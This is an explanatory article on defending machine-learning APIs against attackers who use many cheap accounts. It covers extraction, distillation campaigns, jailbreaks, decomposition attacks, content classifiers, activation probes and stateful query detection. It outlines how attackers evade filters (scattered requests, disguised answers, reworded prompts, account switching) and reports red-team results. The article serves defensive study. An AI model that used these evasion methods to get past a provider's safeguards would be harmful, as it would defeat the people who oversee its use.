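# Defending machine-learning APIs against attackers who open new accounts: per-query and content-level methods

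## Attacks through an API, and why banning accounts is not enough

An application programming interface (API) for a machine-learning model lets customers use the model without holding a copy of it. The customer's program sends an input, such as an image, a row of figures or a paragraph of text. The provider runs the model on its own machines and returns a label, a set of probabilities or a written answer. Each request is a query, and a query together with its answer is an exchange. Each query arrives under an account, which usually has an email address, a means of payment and a secret key, and the provider bills that account.

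Accounts also give the provider its simplest remedy against abuse, which is to slow down or close an account. This works only if new accounts are hard to get. Otherwise, the provider needs defences that work without knowing who sent a query. It can judge a query by its content, compare it with all other users' queries, alter the answer, require more work or money for each query, or search the traffic for one attack spread over many accounts.

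### What attackers seek, and how many queries they need

Some attackers want an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, such as a forbidden picture that passes an image filter or malware that a scanner classifies as ordinary software. An attacker without a copy of the model has to find the change by trial and error. They submit a slightly altered input, keep the alteration if the model's confidence falls, and then try another. Each answer reveals a little about the boundary between two classes. One adversarial image takes roughly hundreds to tens of thousands of queries, with the higher figures where the API returns only a label. Nearly all of those queries closely resemble one another, and a defender can look for that similarity.

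Model extraction means training a copy of a model on the answers it gives. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little this took with the simple models then on sale. Their clearest case is logistic regression, a model that weighs *d* features of an input and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

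where *x* is the input, and the *d* weights *w* and the constant *β* are what the provider wants to keep secret. Rearranging gives ln(P / (1 − P)) = w·x + β, a linear equation with *d* + 1 unknowns. The attacker chose *x* and the API returned P, so *d* + 1 random queries normally give enough equations to solve for the whole model.

Tramèr and colleagues tried their attacks on the prediction services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They needed between 650 and 4,013 queries to make copies that agreed with the original on every input they tested, and the slowest attack took 35 minutes. BigML's lowest rates at the time ran from 10 cents to 5 dollars per 1,000 queries, depending on the subscription, so even the 4,013-query attack would have cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars. When the API returned labels without probabilities,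 the attack needed up to 100 times more queries for some kinds of model, but it still produced copies that matched the target on over 99% of the input space.

Those older figures don't apply to a modern language model, which has far too many parameters for anyone to solve for them this way. The attacker instead collects many written answers and trains another model to imitate them. This kind of extraction is called distillation, and the campaigns that one provider alleged in 2026 range from about 150,000 exchanges to more than 150 million.

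Attackers need far fewer queries to get forbidden answers, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give answers its provider forbids, and a universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. Finding a new one may take many failed attempts, but using one that somebody else has found can take a single query. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits the forbidden task into requests that each look harmless and combines the answers elsewhere, without ever asking the forbidden question. This might take five or ten queries, and the attacker can send each one from a different account.

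### Throttling, banning and the Sybil attack

Throttling limits how many queries an account may send in a minute or a day. Banning closes the account after a run of suspicious queries or one that is bad enough by itself. Both act on the account, but the provider wants to stop the person or organisation behind it. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many users by controlling many accounts, and each new account starts with every per-account counter at zero.

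How much does this cost the attacker? Suppose an attack takes *Q* queries and the provider bans an account after *b* of them. The attacker needs *Q/b* accounts, rounded up. If a query costs *c* and an account costs *a*, the bill is

total cost = Q·c + (Q/b)·a = Q·(c + a/b)

The second form is the more useful one. It shows that a ban, taken alone, works as a surcharge of *a/b* on each query.

Suppose a distillation attack takes 1,000,000 queries at 1 cent each, accounts cost 2 dollars each, and the provider bans an account after 1,000 queries. The attacker needs 1,000 accounts and pays 10,000 dollars for queries and 2,000 for accounts, so the bans raise the cost of the attack by 20%. To double the original cost through banning alone, the provider would have to ban accounts after 200 queries, and many honest customers with a working product send that many in a morning. It could instead keep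 the limit at 1,000 and raise the price of an account to 10 dollars. Actual account prices, and how identity checks affect them, are a separate question.

Throttling changes how long an attack takes. At 1,000 queries a day per account, one account would need 1,000 days to send the million queries, while a thousand accounts would need one day.

Attacks are often easier in practice than in this example. An attacker using stolen cards doesn't pay for the queries, which leaves only the 2,000 dollars for accounts. A free trial for new users makes each additional account cheaper. The ban threshold hardly matters for short attacks. An attacker with a working jailbreak gets the answer before being banned, and a decomposition attack of eight requests, one per account, costs 16 dollars in accounts and leaves no account with enough history to be worth examining.

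The formula also assumes, in the attacker's favour, that banning one account doesn't help the provider identify the others. This assumption fails if the accounts are linkable, meaning that the provider can tell they belong to the same actor, for example through a shared payment card. After detecting one account, the provider can then ban the whole group, including accounts the attacker has paid for and barely used.

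### The campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026

The arithmetic has a real counterpart, although nearly all the evidence for it comes from an interested party, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a post of 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of distilling Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, or about 670 exchanges per account.

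Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which targeted tool use and coding by agents, models that work through a task over many steps. It attributed over 3.4 million to Moonshot, covering agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some of the DeepSeek exchanges, Claude graded answers against a rubric, so that its grades could serve as the reward signal for training another model. In others, it reworded politically sensitive questions into versions safe from censorship.

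Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, the laboratories used commercial proxy services that resell access and run large networks of fraudulent accounts, which it calls "hydra cluster" architectures, across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The proxy service carries out the Sybil attack for the laboratory, which need not open any accounts itself.

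The number of exchanges per account varied a good deal around the average of 670. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall figure.

Anthropic found them partly by looking at who was sending the queries. It correlated IP addresses (the network addresses requests come from), request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says that metadata let it trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that the metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic with coordinated timing, as if to spread the load across them.

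The rest concerns the queries themselves. Anthropic describes an instruction about data analysis that looks harmless on its own. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow capability. The hallmarks Anthropic lists are heavy volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When the company released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours, which would be unlikely if the accounts belonged to unrelated customers.

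Repetition will probably remain a useful signal for longer than shared cards or synchronised timing, which a careful operator can avoid. Someone who wants training data on one capability has to keep asking about it, though they can vary the wording or draw on real users' questions.

Later allegations fit this guess. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections),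 disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic" to a second one. Anthropic now says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against that organisation, instead of banning the accounts individually.

The September report also alleges that Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers, and that Xiaomi replayed its users' sessions through Claude. Dividing Anthropic's figures for exchanges by its figures for accounts gives the load on each account:

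| Campaign, by Anthropic's count | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million a day | over 3,500 | up to about 860 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 270 |
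| Moonshot's relayed requests, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 |

The activity in the bottom row would be hard to catch with any defence based on volume, because 56 requests in ten days is fewer than six a day. A cap low enough to stop that would stop nearly everyone. The content would not have stood out much either, because the requests were real questions from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's model.

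Anthropic has a stake in these numbers, since it sells the product in question and used the February post to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. It published no logs with that post, and it did not give the limit at which it bans an account or the number of honest customers it banned by mistake. Its totals can only cover traffic that it detected and attributed. But Anthropic is not the only accuser. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency issued an alert on 8 September accusing six Chinese AI companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba, of systematically extracting American models.

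The companies have said little in reply. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three laboratories in February (*Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*, 2026). After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours (NDTV Profit, *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*). Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological hegemony. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the wider American allegations as groundless and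 said distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including at US companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

Somebody kept tens of thousands of accounts running and replaced them as Anthropic banned them. For judging defences, this matters more than which laboratory did what. Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that its bans did not stop the attackers, which makes the admission more credible.

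### Memory, error rates and base rates

Defences that do not rely on account identity are either stateless or stateful. A stateless defence evaluates each exchange on its own. One example is a filter that refuses any prompt requesting a weapon. A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier queries, called the query store, and compares new queries with it. If an attacker submits a thousand near-copies of one image, a stateless defence will not detect the attack because each copy looks ordinary on its own, but a stateful defence may detect it.

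The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. A low rate can be misleading when accounts are cheap, because the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and each failure gets one account banned, the attacker expects to use about 1/*s* accounts. An attack success rate of 1% then means about 100 accounts, or 200 dollars at the hypothetical price above. This assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. A filter that refuses a prompt today will probably refuse it tomorrow from another account, so the attacker needs a different attack as well as a new account.

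The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests, or of legitimate conversations, that the defence wrongly refuses. The two rates can differ greatly. With a false-block rate of 0.5% per request and independent errors, a conversation of 20 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong refusal.

When attacks are rare, a filter with a low false-block rate can still refuse far more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95 of the attacks but wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. The filter then refuses about 5,000 legitimate requests a day, and fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are attacks. Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share only to about 2%. Lowering the false-block rate to 0.01% would reduce the number of legitimate requests refused to about 100, and roughly half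 of the flags would be correct.

The base rate, meaning the share of traffic that consists of attacks, depends on the type of attack. Requests for help with a weapon are presumably very rare. Few organisations carry out distillation, but at millions of exchanges a day, distillation requests may not be rare.

Because of base rates, stricter banning can also hurt the wrong people. Suppose the provider in the example closes an account at the first flag. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 99.3% chance of at least one false flag, again if errors are independent, so they will almost certainly lose the account. They may lose a working product, stored data and paying users with it, while a banned attacker loses 2 dollars.

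Every defence therefore has to be judged by what an attacker gains from one more account, as well as by its score against a single attacker with a single account. If accounts are banned after *b* queries, another account gives the attacker *b* more queries. Under a stateless filter, it gives the attacker another attempt, which may be useless if the same prompt fails again. With a stateful defence, the gain depends on whether each account has its own query store or all accounts share one.

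## Classifying the content of each exchange

A content filter checks the query, the answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it finds forbidden material. The filter is often a language model that the provider has trained to distinguish allowed text from forbidden text. It applies the same rule to every account, so opening a new account only gives the attacker more attempts.

Developers also train the main model to refuse, but jailbreaks easily defeat this training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) assembled thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, and 86% of them worked on a version of Claude that had only this training. To block such attempts, they checked both the model's input and its output.

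### Separate filters for the query and the answer

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about content. Some rules cover forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals. Others cover allowed subjects, such as school chemistry and the properties of household products, to keep the filter from refusing too much. A language model without safety training then wrote queries and answers on all these subjects. The researchers translated and reworded this material, disguised some of it with known jailbreak techniques, added harmless text from contractors, and trained two classifiers on the result. To cover a new threat, the provider edits the list and generates new training data.

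The input classifier reads the whole query before the model answers. The output classifier reads only the answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, but the provider can't take back text they have already seen.

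Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and their best-known figures come from both. The first was a prototype that they gave to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 and estimate that 183 took an active part. Red-teamers could earn up to 15,000 dollars for getting the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten with even half the detail of an unfiltered model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

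The second system covered only chemical weapons and used smaller models as classifiers. It blocked over 95% of the test jailbreaks. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, few enough for chance to matter. It increased computation by 23.7%. Most of the increase came from reading queries, since the average query in the sample was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. Sharma and colleagues tested this system with automated attacks but did not put it through the human red-teaming. Anthropic later acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty on this first generation of filters had found one universal jailbreak.

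Both classifiers helped. In a sample of prompts from the red-teaming, 14% got past the model's own safety training alone, 2% got through with the input classifier added, and 0.5% got through with both classifiers.

### Reading the answer in the light of the query

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-examined the two-filter design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two kinds of weakness. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, so that no single passage looks like a request. An attacker can also get the model to disguise its answer so that it looks innocent to a filter that checks the answer without the query.

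These tricks make the model's answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack of this kind and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's accuracy less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the query and then scores the answer alongside it, a batch of tokens at a time. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the instruction that set up the disguise, and the classifier can often detect a request scattered across the query once the model starts putting the pieces together. The change needed no new training method, since the existing input classifier worked well when given both the query and the answer. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses at less than half the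 previous rate per query. Filtering took 50% more computation because a larger model was now reading the answers.

### Screening cheaply and escalating

A classifier cascade reduces the computation needed to check every exchange. A lightweight classifier screens each exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more computationally intensive classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm from the first classifier uses some extra computation but does not cause a refusal, so the provider can set it to flag exchanges far more readily than a filter that refuses on its own.

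If the screen costs *c₁* per exchange, the expensive classifier costs *c₂*, and the screen escalates a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e·c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the screen cost about a third as much as the expensive classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting *c₂* to 1 gives C = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433, so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the expensive classifier on everything. The screen accounts for 0.333/0.433, or about 77%, of that cost.

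The whole system reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient model in the compute-heavy stage accounts for a factor of 3, which leaves about 1.8 for the cascade. This is somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts from these rounded figures.

Under the formula, the cost could not fall below 0.333 even if the screen escalated nothing, so any further large saving had to come from a cheaper screen.

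### Probes on the model's own activations

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. The model has to compute these numbers anyway in order to answer. A linear probe reuses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful:

p_t = σ(w·ψ_t + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

*ψ_t* is a single list of the activations from all layers at token *t*. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training, and *p_t* is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to that token. This is logistic regression, as in the previous section, but here the attacker can choose only the text and never sees the probability.

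The probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would push the probe to give them high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the error at each token in proportion to e^(z_t/τ), where *z_t* is the average of w·ψ + b over the last 16 tokens and *τ* controls how strongly high scores dominate. Tokens with low scores hardly count, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with little penalty, while a confident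 alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd word from stopping an answer. The probe did worse when they left out either the weighting or the averaging.

The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of about 7,000 exchanges recorded during red-teaming, slightly more than a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. This was an easier test than live red-teaming, because the attackers couldn't adapt to the new defence.

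In the final system, a probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The two scores then combine as

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

With *c₁* close to zero and *e* at 0.055, the formula for cascades puts the computation at 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the reduction is over 40-fold, though a factor of 3 again comes from the newer model. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

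Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. At a million requests a day, that would be 500 refusals. Some would be real attacks, so the false-block rate per request must be a little lower than 0.05%.

Anthropic describes the change from the earlier 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the 0.38% was a rise in refusals over a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. A closer comparison is with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the two-filter design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that figure is about a third. The two designs in between refused less than the final one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which may be part of the reason.

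### What the red-teaming counts can show

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack all four designs, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unfiltered model's answers.

| Design | Computation (two filters = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses | Red-team queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
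|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query and answer filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe with classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found only one serious weakness, which took 30 hours. No attack got answers to all eight questions, even at half detail, whereas four attacks on the two-filter design had, after an average of 27 hours of work.

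The counts give fair support to reading the query and answer together. The three newer designs had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the two-filter design. If the newer designs were no better, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in twenty.

The evidence that the final system is the strongest of the four is much weaker. At the two-filter design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. One more discovered weakness would have put the final system behind both earlier designs.

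Even these calculations are generous, because they treat every query as independent, when real red-teamers send long runs of queries while refining one idea. The conditions also changed between campaigns. The filters protected different Claude models, and for the two cascades Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The query totals exclude participants if the filters refused 5% or less of their queries, on the assumption that they were using the free access for something else. That assumption is sensible, but the exclusion makes the denominator depend partly on how often each system refuses.

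The counts also cover only what participants in the bounty programme found. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes that cascade, which did not yet use a probe as the screen, as the production-grade system. The lack of a universal jailbreak in the final system's bounty programme is therefore only limited reassurance.

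The counts also do not measure the risk of a smaller leak. The table omits attacks that fully answer only three of the eight questions, although three answers may be all somebody needs.

### How many tries an attacker needs

If each try gets through with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each try has a probability *p* of 1% of succeeding, the attacker needs 69 tries for a 50% chance of at least one success and 230 for a 90% chance. With *p* at 0.1%, a 90% chance takes 2,302 tries. If the provider bans an account after ten refusals, an attacker with one account has a 9.6% chance of success at *p* = 1%. An attacker who opens 23 accounts gets 230 tries and a 90% chance, at a cost of 46 dollars if each account costs a hypothetical 2 dollars.

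The rates in the table above measure how often a search found a new attack, so they cannot serve as *p*. Once someone has found a working attack, it may succeed nearly every time, from any account, until the provider fixes the filter.

Independence is also a poor assumption, and it can mislead in either direction. It overstates the attacker's chances when some requests never succeed. Suppose half of all forbidden questions get through 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average *p* is 1%, so the formula gives a 95% chance of success after 300 tries. The actual chance for a question picked at random is about 50%, and more tries will hardly improve it. Real questions do vary in this way. In the 2025 red-teaming by Sharma and colleagues, more than 30 reports answered the easiest of the ten questions, but only four answered the hardest. Even an identical prompt can sometimes succeed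 on a later try, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next, and an output classifier that stopped the other answers may miss one.

The formula underestimates an attacker who learns from failure. Each refusal reveals something about what the filter blocks, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Automated search can speed up this learning.

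Long tasks favour the defender because the attacker has to succeed many times. If a task needs *k* separate answers and the attacker makes *N* tries at each, the probability of getting them all is (1 − (1 − p)^N)^k, where *p* is the chance that a single try succeeds. At *p* = 1% and 230 tries per answer, an attacker who needs ten answers has about a 35% chance of getting them all. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle, which is why attackers value it.

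In a similar calculation for a scientific process with 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues estimated that their filters would cut a non-expert's chance of finishing it by a factor of about 100,000. They offered this as an illustration and assumed that every step was equally hard and independent of the others. They also noted that real users could recover from some bad answers by asking again. An attacker with a supply of new accounts can ask again more often.

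### Filters at Google and OpenAI

Google has put activation probes into Gemini, its language model, to detect requests for help with hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them. The probes read only the query, and long queries were the main difficulty. If a probe averages its score over a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, a short forbidden request barely changes the average. The simplest averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks placed inside long prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts solved the problem but used 22 times the resources. The researchers therefore trained on short prompts and changed how the probe combines its scores. The version they selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts.

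They compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a complete language model that they prompted to act as a classifier:

| Test set | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions, wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations, wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Plain attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
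| Attacks that build up over a conversation, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These results can be compared only loosely with Anthropic's. Kramár and colleagues chose many of these test cases because they were hard, and their 6.7% is a share of legitimate security questions, while Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of all traffic. Security questions are also harder to classify. A defender looking for a flaw in their own software often asks the same question as an attacker looking for a flaw in someone else's, whereas few people have an innocent reason to ask how to scale up production of a nerve agent.

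Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other filters because an attacker can't easily manipulate the model's internal activations. Yet Google's selected probe missed twice as many of the rewritten attacks as Flash did, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Rewording the request was often enough to evade the probe, without deliberately manipulating activations. Google's probe differs from Anthropic's in design and subject, so these results don't refute Anthropic's claim, but the advantage seems far from general.

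Google's cascade passes an exchange when the probe's score is low, refuses it when the score is high, and sends it to the language model only when the score is in between. Anthropic's final system, by contrast, always runs its second classifier before refusing. Google's combination of probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

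OpenAI screens exchanges by subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether an exchange concerns biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more computation checks it. This kind of screen will escalate biology students' exchanges as well as attackers', which uses extra computation but need not lead to a refusal. It is weak against requests whose subject is disguised.

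### Refused work, delay and narrow coverage

A content filter does little harm to most customers. It does not change the answers it lets through, and a stateless filter adds little privacy risk because it needs no record of past queries. Most false blocks affect people whose legitimate work resembles prohibited work. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Even with a service-wide rate of 0.05%, a toxicologist could therefore be wrongly refused much more often.

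Google built this uneven burden into the probe's threshold. In setting it, Kramár and colleagues counted a wrongly flagged ordinary request 25 times as heavily as a wrongly flagged security question and ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This is reasonable for a company with mostly ordinary users, but it leaves security professionals with more wrongly flagged questions.

OpenAI's remedy is to relax the rules for people it has vetted. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 invites security professionals to apply for models with fewer safeguards. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI planned to open advanced security work to a group of testers first and to other defenders later. The safeguards it lists for GPT-5.5 also combine a conversation monitor with action against individual users and access based on trust. The account matters again under such schemes because the filter no longer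 applies one rule to everybody, and a vetted account becomes much more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary one.

A provider that filters an answer while the model writes it can hold back each piece of text until the classifier has scored it, which slows the answer down, or release the text at once and risk stopping too late. Sharma and colleagues measured how often harmful text gets out by cutting off blocked answers at the token where their output classifier would have stepped in. In 1.17% of about 10,000 attacks, the part already released was harmful. During the earlier bounty programme, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which was enough to produce what first looked like a universal jailbreak. In a cascade, the more compute-intensive classifier also has to process the earlier part of the exchange after the screen flags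 it. This delays only the escalated traffic, about one exchange in 18 in Anthropic's final system.

Narrow coverage is harder to fix. Anthropic built these classifiers for weapons and Google built its probes for hacking, and neither filter covers subjects outside its rules. The provider can add subjects, but with each one the filter will mistakenly refuse more honest users. Distillation, the search for adversarial examples and decomposition attacks are among the attacks that contain no forbidden subject. The evidence of these attacks is in how the queries relate to one another, which a stateless filter cannot use.

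## Comparing each query with a record shared by all accounts

A stateful defence can detect an attacker searching for an adversarial example because the search uses near-identical queries. Researchers have developed this approach since 2019, mainly for image classifiers. Whether it works when attackers can easily open new accounts depends largely on whose earlier queries it stores.

### Why the search repeats itself

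The attacker starts with a picture *x₀* and wants a picture *xₙ* that the model mislabels, although the distance between the two is less than a small amount *ε*:

‖xₙ − x₀‖ < ε

An attacker with a copy of the model could calculate which way to change each pixel, but one using an API has to estimate it. They add a little random noise to the picture, send the result and see how the answer changes. After enough samples, they take a short step in the most promising direction and repeat the process. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this produces many nearly identical queries, because the steps are short and the samples cluster around each step. At its default settings, one attack they tested sends 200 slightly different versions of a picture to choose a single step.

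Unrelated customers rarely send pictures as similar as an attacker's consecutive queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) measured three attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random photographs.

A defence that exploits this has five parts, which Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, set out in general form. A feature extractor turns each query into a compact description, and a distance function measures how much two descriptions differ. The query store holds the descriptions of earlier queries. A threshold sets how close a new query may come to them, and when a query comes too close, the defence takes some action, such as refusing it or banning the account. If H(x) is the description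 of query *x* and *τ* is the threshold, the defence flags *x* when some stored query *y* satisfies

‖H(x) − H(y)‖ ≤ τ

### One record for each account

Chen and colleagues kept a separate query store for every user. Their feature extractor was a neural network trained to give similar descriptions, each 256 numbers long, to pictures that look alike. For each new query, the defence calculated the average distance to the 50 nearest queries from the same account. It flagged the query if that average fell below a threshold, which they set so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would be flagged. After flagging a query, the defence cleared that user's store and banned the account.

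In a test of the defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs, the Boundary attack still succeeded every time. This attack moves along the border between two classes towards the original picture. It took an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 detections, so the attacker would have needed roughly 288 accounts to produce one adversarial picture.

Dividing the two figures gives about 51 queries per detection. The defence cannot flag anything until an account has 50 stored queries, so it caught each account almost as soon as it could. The attack still continued because the next account began with an empty store.

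The detector therefore works like a ban after 51 queries, and its strength depends on the price of an account. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 image classification queries at the time, so the queries for this attack would have cost about $22. The accounts would add $576 at a hypothetical price of $2 each, or about $14 at 5 cents each. The most effective evasion strategy that Chen and colleagues found reduced the number of accounts to 97, but it succeeded only 76% of the time. An attacker who switched accounts after every 50 queries would need about 295 accounts for the original attack, but the provider would flag none of them, and the attacker could reuse them all once the stored queries expired.

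### One record for everybody

Blacklight instead stores the queries from every account together and refuses a flagged query without banning anyone. It compares queries from a new account with the same record, so an attacker who switches accounts gets the same refusal.

The store has to hold far more queries as a result, and comparing pictures directly is too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet photograph with a million earlier ones. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint:

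1. It rounds the pixel values, sorting the 256 brightness levels into bins 50 levels wide. Most tiny changes disappear at this point.
2. It lays the values out in one long line and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, which gives 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 windows. For ImageNet the window is 50 values wide.
3. It hashes each window. A hash function turns the window into a large number that looks random and that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original values. Blacklight also mixes in a secret random value, called a salt, so that outsiders can't calculate the hashes themselves.
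4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.
5. It flags the query if more than 25 of these hashes also appear in any one stored fingerprint.

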